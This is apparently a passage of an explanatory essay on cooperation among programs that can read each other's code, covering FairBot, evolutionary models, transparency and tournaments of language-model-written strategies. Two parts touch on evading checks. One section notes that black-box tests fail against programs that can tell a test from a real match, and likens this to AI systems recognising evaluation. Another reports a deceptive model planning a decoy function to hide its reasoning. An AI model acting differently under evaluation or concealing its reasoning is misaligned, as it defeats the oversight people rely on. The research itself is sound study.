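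For example, suppose that exploiting a cooperator earned only 1 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would then both be stable. In a population of defectors, the mutants would earn 1 against residents, just as residents do, and 2 against each other, so they would spread. A cheat that gave the signal and then defected would earn 1 against the mutants instead of 2, so cheats could not spread among them.

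In the prisoner's dilemma, the handshake works only for a while. Let *s* be the share of agents that signal and cooperate with other signallers, and *h* the share of cheats that signal and always defect. The rest defect without signalling. The average payoffs are:

- Honest signaller: 1 + *s* − *h*
- Cheat: 1 + 2*s*
- Plain defector: 1

Honest signallers spread at the expense of plain defectors as long as they outnumber the cheats, but cheats always earn more than honest signallers. Once cheats are common, the signal carries no information and everyone soon defects again. A mutant with a new signal can then restart the process.

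Biologists know the same problem from "green-beard" genes. W. D. Hamilton described the idea in 1964, and Richard Dawkins named it in 1976 after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. Such a gene could spread even among unrelated individuals. But a mutant that kept the beard and stopped helping would receive help without giving any, and would spread at the expense of the original gene.

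Cheats succeed in both cases because the signal is separate from the behaviour, so a mutation can keep the signal and change the behaviour. CliqueBot prevents this by using its entire code as the signal. A program can't change how it behaves without changing its code, and then the remaining CliqueBots no longer recognise it. FairBot doesn't need an agreed signal. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and a sound proof system can't prove that a defector will.

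A cheat can still show one program and run another. A proof can't detect this, because it concerns only the text that the program was given. The organiser of a tournament can prevent it by collecting the programs and running them itself. Agents that meet without an organiser need some other way to check that the code they see is the code that runs.

### Handshakes that evolved without a designer

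In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opening moves can serve as a signal, or handshake. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found that handshakes can evolve even when nobody builds them in. They tested 164 strategies in pairs, with populations of 2 to 14 players. They used the same birth-and-replacement process as Nowak and colleagues and ran it until one strategy had taken over. Fitness was the total payoff from 200-round matches.

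Three of the strategies were small machines that Knight and colleagues had trained for this process. An evolutionary algorithm altered the machines at random and kept the ones most likely to take over a population in which they started with half the places. After fewer than 50 generations, two of the three had developed handshakes:

- TF1 opens with two cooperations and a defection, and goes on cooperating if its opponent has done the same.
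- TF2 opens with a cooperation and a defection. Against a copy of itself it defects once more and then cooperates for the rest of the match.
- TF3, which trained in matches with occasional errors, has no handshake. It cooperates with any strategy that doesn't defect more than a few times.

The table compares them with Collective Strategy, an older program deliberately designed with a handshake. The figures are for populations of 14. A single neutral mutant would take over such a population 7.1 per cent of the time.

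| Strategy | Handshake | Average chance that a lone invader replaces it | Rank as an invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | Designed | 0.2% | 23rd |
| TF1 | Evolved | 0.3% | 46th |
| TF2 | Evolved | 0.5% | 30th |
| TF3 | None | 4.1% | 16th |

The strategies with handshakes were the hardest to replace, but not the best at invading. The best invader was a machine trained to maximise its total payoff in tournaments, and on average it took over the population 21 per cent of the time. None of the machines trained for payoff seems to have developed a handshake. A handshake needs at least one early defection to set it apart from ordinary cooperation, and many otherwise cooperative opponents retaliate. A rare mutant with a handshake mostly meets other strategies, so it risks retaliation in nearly every match and seldom benefits from being recognised.

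Programs that read code can recognise each other without defecting. But CliqueBot and FairBot differ in a similar way, since CliqueBot is better at resisting invaders and FairBot, when it is rare, can cooperate with more of the programs it meets.

Long matches also limit what a cheat can gain. If an opponent completes TF1's handshake and then defects, TF1 defects too, so the cheat profits for only a round or so. An older strategy, Handshake, keeps cooperating after the opening whatever its opponent does. Its most dangerous opponent replaced it 49 per cent of the time in populations of 14, compared with 8 per cent for Collective Strategy. These contests had no mutations, so the results don't show how long TF1's handshake would last if cheats could evolve to exploit it.

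### Constrained maximizers and visible honesty

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a human counterpart of FairBot in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximizer" does whatever best serves its own interests, given what others do. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to become a constrained maximizer, because constrained maximizers gain cooperation that others would refuse to straightforward maximizers.

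The obvious objection is that people can't see each other's dispositions, so a straightforward maximizer can pose as a constrained one and take the higher payoff. Gauthier replied that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

How good this judgement has to be is easy to work out. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for its own type. If constrained maximizers have share *r*, they earn 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* on average. Straightforward maximizers earn 1 + 2*rq*. Constraint pays when

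*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half of the population is constrained, constrained agents must recognise each other more than three times as often as they mistake an unconstrained agent for a constrained one. The ratio must be more than 11 if a tenth of the population is constrained, and more than two even if nearly everyone is.

A FairBot that can reliably read its opponent's code never cooperates with a defector, so *q* is zero and constraint is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. A FairBot that fails to verify many cooperative programs spreads more slowly, but other programs still can't exploit it. Failing to recognize a cooperator is therefore a much less serious error than trusting a defector.

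The economist Robert Frank asked a similar question in 1987, in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* A conscience stops people from taking advantage of others, but honest people can still earn more than cheats if their conscience shows in an outward sign that is hard to fake, such as blushing, because they can then find each other and work together. How well they do depends on how reliable the sign is, and they can coexist with cheats when it is informative but imperfect.

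Looking for the sign may also take effort. If it does, people have little reason to check their partners while cheats are rare, so cheats can spread. FairBots have the same problem when modelling their partners lowers their payoff, because CooperateBots outperform them whenever DefectBots are scarce.

### The evolution of preferences

Economists have turned Frank's question into a general theory of how preferences evolve. In these models, agents inherit preferences instead of a fixed strategy. They act rationally on those preferences but reproduce according to their material payoffs. An agent that dislikes exploiting others may still do well if its opponents know this and treat it differently as a result.

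This advantage disappears if preferences are hidden. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, showed that purely self-interested preferences are then locally stable in essentially any standard environment, if society divides into many groups. They are also globally stable in a large set of environments. A hidden preference doesn't affect how others behave, so it can only lead its owner away from the choice with the highest payoff.

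*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares visible and hidden preferences. *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004) summarises an earlier version of the results. When agents observe each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, which rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When they don't, stability reduces to neutral stability in the original game, so mutual defection remains stable.

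Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied agents that only sometimes observe their opponent's preferences. Even very rare observation can destabilise an equilibrium such as mutual defection. Suppose mutants in a population of defectors cooperate only when they see for certain that they have met each other, which happens in a fraction *p* of their meetings. The mutants earn 1 + *p* on average from each other and 1 from defectors, while defectors always earn 1. The mutants therefore spread for any *p* above zero.

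How often information arrives matters less than how reliable it is. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often agents receive it. For example, suppose mutants make up 1 per cent of a population of defectors and cooperate when they see a signal that appears in 55 per cent of their meetings with other mutants and 45 per cent of their meetings with residents. Nearly all the opponents they cooperate with are then defectors, so the mutants earn about 0.56 on average, while the residents earn slightly more than 1.

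#### When visible preferences are not enough

Accurate information about preferences doesn't always lead to cooperation either. Norman's agents have a bias *x* towards one of the moves, which they experience as an addition to their payoff, and they see their own and their opponent's biases with a little noise. Write *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* for the payoffs from exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited. An agent biased towards cooperation wants to return cooperation if *x* is greater than *T* − *R*, and to return defection if *x* is less than *P* − *S*. Both are possible only if

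*T* − *R* < *P* − *S*,

so that defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector. When this holds, Norman found that a set of populations that cooperate is stable, in the sense that a population starting near the set stays near it. When defecting gains more against a cooperator, the stable populations are those that defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting gains exactly 1 in both cases, so no bias makes an agent cooperate conditionally.

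The same condition appears in a model with a different kind of preference. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) models agents that each put a weight δ on their opponent's payoff and 1 − δ on their own. Every agent knows its opponent's δ, and both play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they see it. An agent prefers to return cooperation if its δ is above (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*), and to return defection if its δ is below (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*). Agents with δ between these two values are conditional cooperators.

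Salahshour and Couzin simulated populations of 10,000 agents that all began completely selfish. The payoffs were 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Cooperation evolved when the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 4, even though defection remained dominant until that payoff reached 5. At a payoff of 4.5, the conditional cooperators were the agents with δ between 0.1 and 0.2. Selfish agents did badly because these conditional cooperators defected against them.

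Cooperation rose and fell in cycles. When two conditional cooperators meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and they sometimes fail to cooperate. Unconditional cooperators avoid these failures, so they earn more and spread until defectors can exploit them. Two FairBots always cooperate when their proof limits are large enough, so CooperateBots have no such advantage over them unless reading lowers a FairBot's payoff.

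Conditional cooperators can't exist in this model when the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Whatever its opponent does, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its opponent's by 2, so every agent with δ above one third always cooperates and every agent with δ below one third always defects. Knowing an opponent's preferences exactly doesn't change this. FairBot can cooperate conditionally in the same game because it responds to a proof that its opponent will cooperate instead of weighing payoffs. An agent that can show others its decision rule can therefore achieve more than one that can show them only its preferences.

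Cooperation can also evolve without visibility if similar agents meet often enough. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that when preferences are private, the stable ones combine self-interest with a concern for doing what would be right if everyone did it. The weight on this moral concern depends on how strongly matching brings similar agents together.

Cooperators can spread among defectors much more easily when agents can read each other's code. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability *r*. A rare cooperator that nobody can identify then earns 2*r* on average, which beats the defectors' payoff of 1 only if *r* is above one half. For FairBots, *r* only has to exceed the payoff they lose by modelling their opponents.

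### Undetectable deviations

Between these extremes, an agent may have partial information about its opponent's program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program in the library, and a "transparency map" determines which belief each possible opponent produces. If the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, the result is the ordinary open-source game. If every opponent produces the same belief, the programs get no information about each other.

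They say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief it might receive and every move it might want to make, it could submit some other program that

- looks the same to the opponent, meaning that it produces the same belief, and
- makes the desired move on receiving that belief.

If both players can deviate undetected, the possible outcomes of program equilibrium without randomisation are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

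Suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. Row could replace its program with one that looks the same to Column but defects. Column's program would receive the same belief as before and would still cooperate, so Row would earn 3 instead of 2. The original pair therefore wasn't an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does when code is fully readable.

The information can be quite detailed and still be useless if it doesn't reveal how a program will act in the match itself. For it to be useless, every group of programs that look alike must contain at least one that plays each move, so with eight programs and two moves there can be up to four distinguishable groups.

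Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, where an observer sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs. The program can behave differently on every other input without being caught, so tests deter defection only if it can't distinguish a test from a real match. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

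### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also tested what happens when programs have partial information about each other. They used the same eight-program library and payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their simulations with readable code, in which every population had reached full cooperation. They adapted each program to act on beliefs about its opponent. The adapted FairBot considers every program its opponent might be and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call its caution. This version is exploitable because it can cooperate even when its actual opponent is not one of the programs it would cooperate with.

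The transparency level *t* is the average fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a level of 0.48 means that the information provides about 1.4 bits on average. The beliefs give the most weight to programs that resemble the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance both behaviourally, by counting the opponents against which two programs make different moves, and syntactically, by comparing the structure of their code.

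Overall similarity between programs can be misleading. OBot and TitForTatBot each make a different move from FairBot against only two of the eight programs. An imperfect behavioural signal about FairBot therefore gives them equal weight, even though OBot defects against FairBot and TitForTatBot cooperates with it.

For each combination of 101 transparency levels and nine levels of caution, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria and simulated populations from random starting mixtures. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8 with behavioural signals, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which this happened for each level of caution of 0.5 or higher.

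| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agents that demand certainty before they cooperate need complete transparency. This is partly because Duclaux and colleagues construct beliefs that give every program in the library at least a tiny probability until transparency is complete. Even at a transparency of 0.99, a FairBot with a caution of 1 can't rule out DefectBot, so it never cooperates. A signal that sometimes identified an opponent with certainty could allow cooperation at a much lower average transparency.

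Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of transparency with behavioural signals. These were 0.03 for a caution of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 for a caution of 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 for a caution of 0.9. In these ranges the population kept cycling among FairBot, CUPOD, EBot and TitForTatBot, and about a fifth of matches ended in mutual cooperation.

The single threshold also depends on FairBot having no short enough proofs that DBot and EBot cooperate with it. If it has such proofs, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but more cautious agents also have cooperative equilibria in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them.

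An average level of transparency can be misleading because it can be high even when agents cannot tell a fair agent from a defector. None of the eight programs is a mimic. Suppose we add a ninth that looks exactly like FairBot but always defects, and that agents can identify the other seven programs perfectly. Transparency is still about 0.93 by Duclaux and colleagues' measure, but an agent that sees either FairBot or the mimic considers the two equally likely. FairBots with a caution above one half then refuse to cooperate even with each other, while less cautious FairBots cooperate with the mimic and lose to it.

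### Agents that see only one number

Agents can also cooperate when all they learn about each other is a single number, the difference between their decision rules. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies agents that cooperate if this difference is small enough. The number might come from a mediator, or from evidence that the same code base produced both agents.

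A mediator that reports how different the two agents are can support the same cooperative outcomes as fully readable code, given the right measure of difference. A measure with two values is enough. The mediator reports 0 if both players have submitted the prescribed rules and 1 otherwise, and each prescribed rule punishes the opponent if the report is 1. In effect, the mediator carries out CliqueBot's comparison for the agents.

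More natural measures allow fewer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in games like the prisoner's dilemma used here, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets a few intuitive conditions, such as being lowest for exact copies. Fully readable programs can get stuck in very unequal equilibria, but these require the agents to treat each other very differently, which very similar agents can't do.

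In their simplest example, agents differ only in a threshold θ. Each agent sees only the sum of the distance between the two thresholds and a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. It cooperates if this sum is at most its own θ. Two agents with θ = 1 always cooperate. If one of them lowers its threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1. That agent then cooperates with probability 0.8, and its opponent's probability of cooperating also falls, to 0.9.

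Whether the change raises the agent's payoff depends on the game. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it lowers the agent's payoff from 3 to 2.9. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the equilibrium is strict whenever an opponent's cooperation raises an agent's payoff by more than twice as much as the agent's own cooperation lowers it. Under that condition, selection therefore removes rare mutants with any other threshold.

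With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is worth exactly twice as much, and the agent with the lower threshold still earns 2. This equilibrium isn't neutrally stable. The mutants earn 1.9 from each other, while the residents earn only 1.7 from the mutants, so the mutants spread. Once they have taken over, a slightly less cooperative mutant can replace them in the same way, and this repeats until the population reaches mutual defection.

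The type of noise matters too. If the random number follows a bell curve instead, the players are in equilibrium in this game only when their thresholds are equal and no higher than the value where the curve peaks. In equilibrium, even exact copies cooperate at most half the time and earn at most 1.5 each.

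## Populations of programs written by people, by language models or by gradient descent

In the simulations with an eight-program library, FairBot spread because researchers had included it in every starting population. Outside those simulations, someone has to write a fair program before selection can favour it, and the program has to run on a real computer. People, language models and learning algorithms have produced agents for games in which players can read each other. Few of these agents resemble FairBot, and the successful ones don't search for proofs.

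### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran an open tournament on LessWrong. Each program received its opponent's source code, had ten seconds to choose a move, and played one round against every other program. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, with the winner biased towards defection.

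Luck strongly influenced this order. Three entrants submitted CooperateBots, which behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader later replayed the whole tournament 100 times. Two programs that nearly always defected had the highest average scores, 37.1 and 36.2, and the original winner came third with 35.0.

The leader in the replay cooperated only with CooperateBots. Its author hoped to fool programs that check how an opponent treats CooperateBot before trusting it. The runner-up's author intended it to behave more like PrudentBot, cooperating with opponents that simulated it properly and defecting against the rest. So few opponents qualified that it always defected.

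The fair entries relied on simulation instead of proof. A program that mimicked its opponent averaged 29.6 and came ninth. One that combined mimicry with a trick for exploiting other simulators averaged 34.4 and came fourth. A variation on PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code, and averaged 26.6, hardly better than the CooperateBots.

These scores are payoffs in a population where every entry has the same share, so they describe only the first generation. Defectors scored well because so many entries were easy to exploit. Of the programs that cooperated with the replay's runner-up, all but two would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. Selection would remove such programs, and defectors would then score much lower. Several commenters expected the random programs to fail in a second tournament, because a program can easily detect randomness and defect.

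### Programs written by language models

A language model can write a program, see how it performs and then rewrite it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether such models understand strategic code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments removed and classes renamed, and 84 per cent with the other names scrambled as well.

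The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. If fair agents always recognised one another and detected even 88 per cent of the defectors posing as fair agents, they would earn more than those defectors once fair agents made up about 14 per cent of the population.

In the main experiments, agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for any coin, but the opponent loses two if the coin is the opponent's colour, so players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

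Each pair of agents went through ten stages, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the process ten times. At each stage, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, wrote a plan in English, and turned it into code. The finished program also received the opponent's current code and could analyse it during the game.

Each agent had one of three instructions. GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether each new program was meant to exploit the opponent's last program, defend against it, copy it or mislead its author, or was unrelated to it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the replicator equation to calculate which types would take over a population.

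| Agent type | Instruction | Typical programs | Stable in the prisoner's dilemma | Stable in the Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Maximise your score, but don't deceive or harm the opponent | Mostly defensive, with some copying | Yes | No |
| Payoff-maximising | Maximise your score | Both exploitative and defensive | No | Yes |
| Deceptive | Maximise your score, and mislead the opponent where this helps | The most attempts at exploitation, and nearly all the attempts to mislead | Yes | No |

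Cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents all earned the most against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either all cooperative or all deceptive agents, depending on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture.

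In this model, instructions to a language model spread through the population, and the same instruction may produce a different program each time. The results therefore show how well the instructions do against each other, but provide little evidence about whether a particular program can resist a mutant.

### Whether any of these programs worked like FairBot

None of the programs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe cooperated on the basis of a proof, and the study didn't include formal verification. Many programs did analyse their opponent's code at first. The researchers measured this by tracing how the text of the opponent's program affected each program's decisions. The effect was greatest in the first stage and fell sharply after that in both games.

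The agents still responded to each other. After the first stage, only 9.9 per cent of programs had no clear connection to the opponent's previous program. But the language model now did the analysis between games, and the programs it wrote relied on the moves made during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and turned into variants of tit-for-tat.

For example, Kimi-K2 wrote a deceptive agent for the Coin Game after reading the opponent's last program, which always headed for a coin by a fixed rule. Kimi-K2 copied that rule into its own program to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move. Its plan also included a decoy function to hide the prediction, but the published program has no such function. The new program did not read the opponent's current code, so it would have predicted poorly if the opponent had changed its rule. FairBot avoids this problem by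 analysing the code its opponent is about to run.

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own. Two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs played 20 rounds. Over ten such matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

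This is much more flexible than CliqueBot's exact comparison. But the instructions suggested crude tests, such as counting how often the words for cooperation and defection appear, and a defector could easily pass them. They also suggested falling back on tit-for-tat when the code was hard to interpret, and that alone could explain much of the cooperation. The experiment included no defectors, so it can't show whether these programs would survive among them.

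A one-shot game would be a better test, because programs would have no past moves to rely on. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six recent language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The models had no way to read each other, and all of them defected throughout. Cooperation rose when the researchers added repetition, reputations, a mediator or binding contracts, and rose further when they let the more successful models spread. The researchers didn't test readable programs.

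### Strategies in plain language

In the closest recent experiment, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament between nine short strategies written in English instead of code. In each game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Every pair plays twice, so each strategy is the dictator once.

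Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing then lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Two matches with the roles reversed therefore amount to a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player about five times what the cooperator loses, compared with twice in the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Several of the strategies closely resemble familiar programs. Like FairBot, Mirror shares with anyone who would share with it. Cooperation Coalition is similar to PrudentBot but stricter, taking from defectors and from anyone who is generous to defectors. Chivalry treats others as they would treat an unconditional sharer, just as TitForTatBot does.

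The table gives the published scores for five strategies. The last column uses the same decisions with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | Similar program | Published score | Score with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | FairBot | 59.06 | 17 |
| Cooperation Coalition | PrudentBot | 59.01 | 20 |
| Chivalry | TitForTatBot | 57.65 | 18 |
| Generous | CooperateBot | 48.08 | 10 |
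| Selfish | DefectBot | 40.43 | 11 |

Mirror's narrow win depends on how much a share is worth relative to what the giver gives up. Cooperation Coalition gains 0.68 by taking from each of five strategies that Mirror shares with, or 3.40 in total, but Chivalry punishes it by withholding a share worth 3.43. When a share is worth only twice what the giver gives up, the punishment is too weak and Cooperation Coalition wins easily.

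Glass also modelled a population in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Under strong selection, about 80 per cent of random starting mixtures ended with equal thirds of Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and another conditional cooperator. The rest ended with Mirror, Chivalry, Generous and two other cooperative strategies. So unconditional cooperators disappear when the strategy resembling PrudentBot is common, and survive when the one resembling TitForTatBot protects them. When cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up, a population that starts with equal shares of every strategy still ends in a cooperative mixture led by Mirror.

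The three strategies end up with equal thirds because the model assigns equal shares to strategies with equal payoffs. Under the replicator equation, they could coexist in any proportions, and those proportions could drift. The model also has no payoff penalty for reading an opponent's program, so its results don't show whether such a penalty would undermine Mirror.

When two Mirrors meet, their text doesn't determine the outcome, because mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with it. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but the language model judging the Mirrors has to choose. In the published transcript, it chose sharing on the grounds that reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat cooperate with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choice as the judge in 79 of the tournament's 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. Cooperation between Mirrors therefore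 depends on a judge that interprets them charitably, and if each agent used its own judge, the two judges would need to agree.

### Learning to cooperate in small steps

Most machine-learning systems improve by making many small changes to numerical parameters. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied two selfish players who learn in this way while each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. Player *i* chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability

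*p*ᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here θⱼ is the other player's number, and the coupling γ determines how strongly a player's behaviour responds to it. When γ is zero, the players ignore each other.

Suppose both numbers are zero, so both players cooperate half of the time, and γ is 0.75. If Row raises its number to 0.1, its own probability of cooperating rises by about 0.025, and Column's rises by about 0.0187. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Row's own cooperation costs it 1 and Column's is worth 2. Row therefore gains

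2 × 0.0187 − 0.025 ≈ 0.012.

If γ were 0.25, Column's probability would rise by only about 0.006 and Row would lose about 0.012, so a selfish learner would move towards defection.

The direction changes at an exact threshold. If *S* is the payoff from being exploited, learners who start near zero move towards cooperation when γ is greater than

γ\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

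The numerator adds the payoff a player loses by cooperating with a cooperator, *T* − *R*, to the payoff it loses by cooperating with a defector, *P* − *S*. The denominator adds the payoff a cooperator gains when its opponent cooperates instead of defecting, *R* − *S*, to the payoff a defector gains, *T* − *P*. The threshold is 1/2 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 3/7 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Todorov and colleagues tried 100 values of γ with 20 random starts each, and learners switched from defection to cooperation very close to the predicted value.

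When cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, the threshold is *c*/*b*. Two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium only if each one's probability of copying its opponent, 1 − ε, is also at least *c*/*b*.

The threshold also applies to a population in which everyone has the same number, because a rare mutant with a slightly higher number gains or loses exactly as a learner does when it takes a small step. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2 whatever number the population shares. If γ is above 1/2, selection favours slightly more cooperative mutants until the population reaches the upper limit of 5.

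#### Cooperation that a large change can exploit

A population that reaches cooperation in small steps may still be vulnerable to a large one. Suppose γ is 0.7 and everyone has reached 5. A mutant at −5 cooperates with the residents 18 per cent of the time, while they cooperate with it 82 per cent of the time. The mutant earns about 2.45 and the residents earn 2. With these payoffs, γ must be at least about 0.9 to prevent any mutant from gaining in this way.

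Todorov and colleagues found the same gap with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Full cooperation wasn't an equilibrium at a γ of 0.7, even though this is well above the threshold of 3/7, because a player could gain about 1 by deviating. It was an equilibrium at a γ of 1.5.

In these experiments, the researchers chose how strongly players respond to each other, and also let small neural networks learn this. The players reached cooperation when the networks started with a coupling of 1.5, but not reliably when the networks started with no response to either player's number.

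A likely reason is that a player's responsiveness changes only its own move. The other player reacts to θ, not to its opponent's responsiveness, so a player gains nothing directly by becoming more responsive. FairBot, by contrast, reads its opponent's whole program, including the part that determines how the opponent responds, so it can reward responsiveness.

### Simulating and inspecting real code

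Anyone entering a fair program in a tournament has to choose a way to predict opponents. The ε-grounded FairBot is simple to write, but its chains of simulations can take a long time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 forum post, describes an attempt to avoid these chains by cooperating with any opponent that is "nice", meaning that it wouldn't exploit an opponent it expected to cooperate.

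The first version ran the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did. TitForTatBot uses the same test. This test fails against a program that checks whether its opponent ignores source code, then cooperates if it does and defects if it doesn't. The leader in the replay of the 2013 tournament also cooperated with CooperateBots to pass such tests.

The second version edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing any simulation of the match between them with the answer "cooperate". It then checks whether the edited code could still defect, which doesn't start a chain of simulations. The edited ε-grounded FairBot clearly could not, because it either cooperates at once or copies the result of a simulation that now always cooperates.

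The program doesn't cooperate with its own copies. It inspects code instead of simulating, so a copy contains no simulation to replace. A population of these programs would therefore defect against each other and earn 1 each, no more than DefectBots do.

The other problem is that an opponent can pass the test but run out of time in the real match. Suppose it simulates the other program for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if the simulation hasn't finished. With the simulation replaced, the edited version always cooperates, so it passes. In the real match, the opponent may run out of time and defect against a program that cooperates because it passed. FairBot can't make this mistake if its proof system is sound, because it cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate in the actual match, time limit included.

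A reply to the post suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. Every match would then end, but programs would still need a rule for what to do when the steps ran out.

### Proof search on an ordinary computer

FairBot is difficult to run because it has to search through so many possible proofs. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 characters. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to check them all, and useful proofs are much longer than 20 characters.

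In Open Problem 4, Critch and colleagues ask for two FairBots, written in a language designed for machine-checked proofs such as HOL/ML or Coq, that search more intelligently and can cooperate on an ordinary computer. They also ask how different the two programs could be and still cooperate.

A FairBot that tried only a few promising proofs would still be unexploitable, because it would cooperate only after checking a valid one. Mutual cooperation is harder to reach, because the argument from Löb's theorem requires each program to act on a suitable proof if one exists, and a search that stops early may miss it. Starting both searches with the same known proof would solve this, but two authors who had never been in contact might choose different proofs.

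A commenter on the 2013 tournament proposed another approach, in which entrants submit machine-checkable proofs about their programs and the organiser verifies them. A defector would have no valid proof to submit. Checking a proof is much faster than searching for one. Language models could plausibly write such proofs, since AI agents wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues.

CooperateBot could use a single short proof with every opponent. A FairBot's action depends on its opponent, so it might need a new proof for each new design. Supplying proofs in advance would therefore reduce the work required to be fair, but CooperateBot would still have less work to do.
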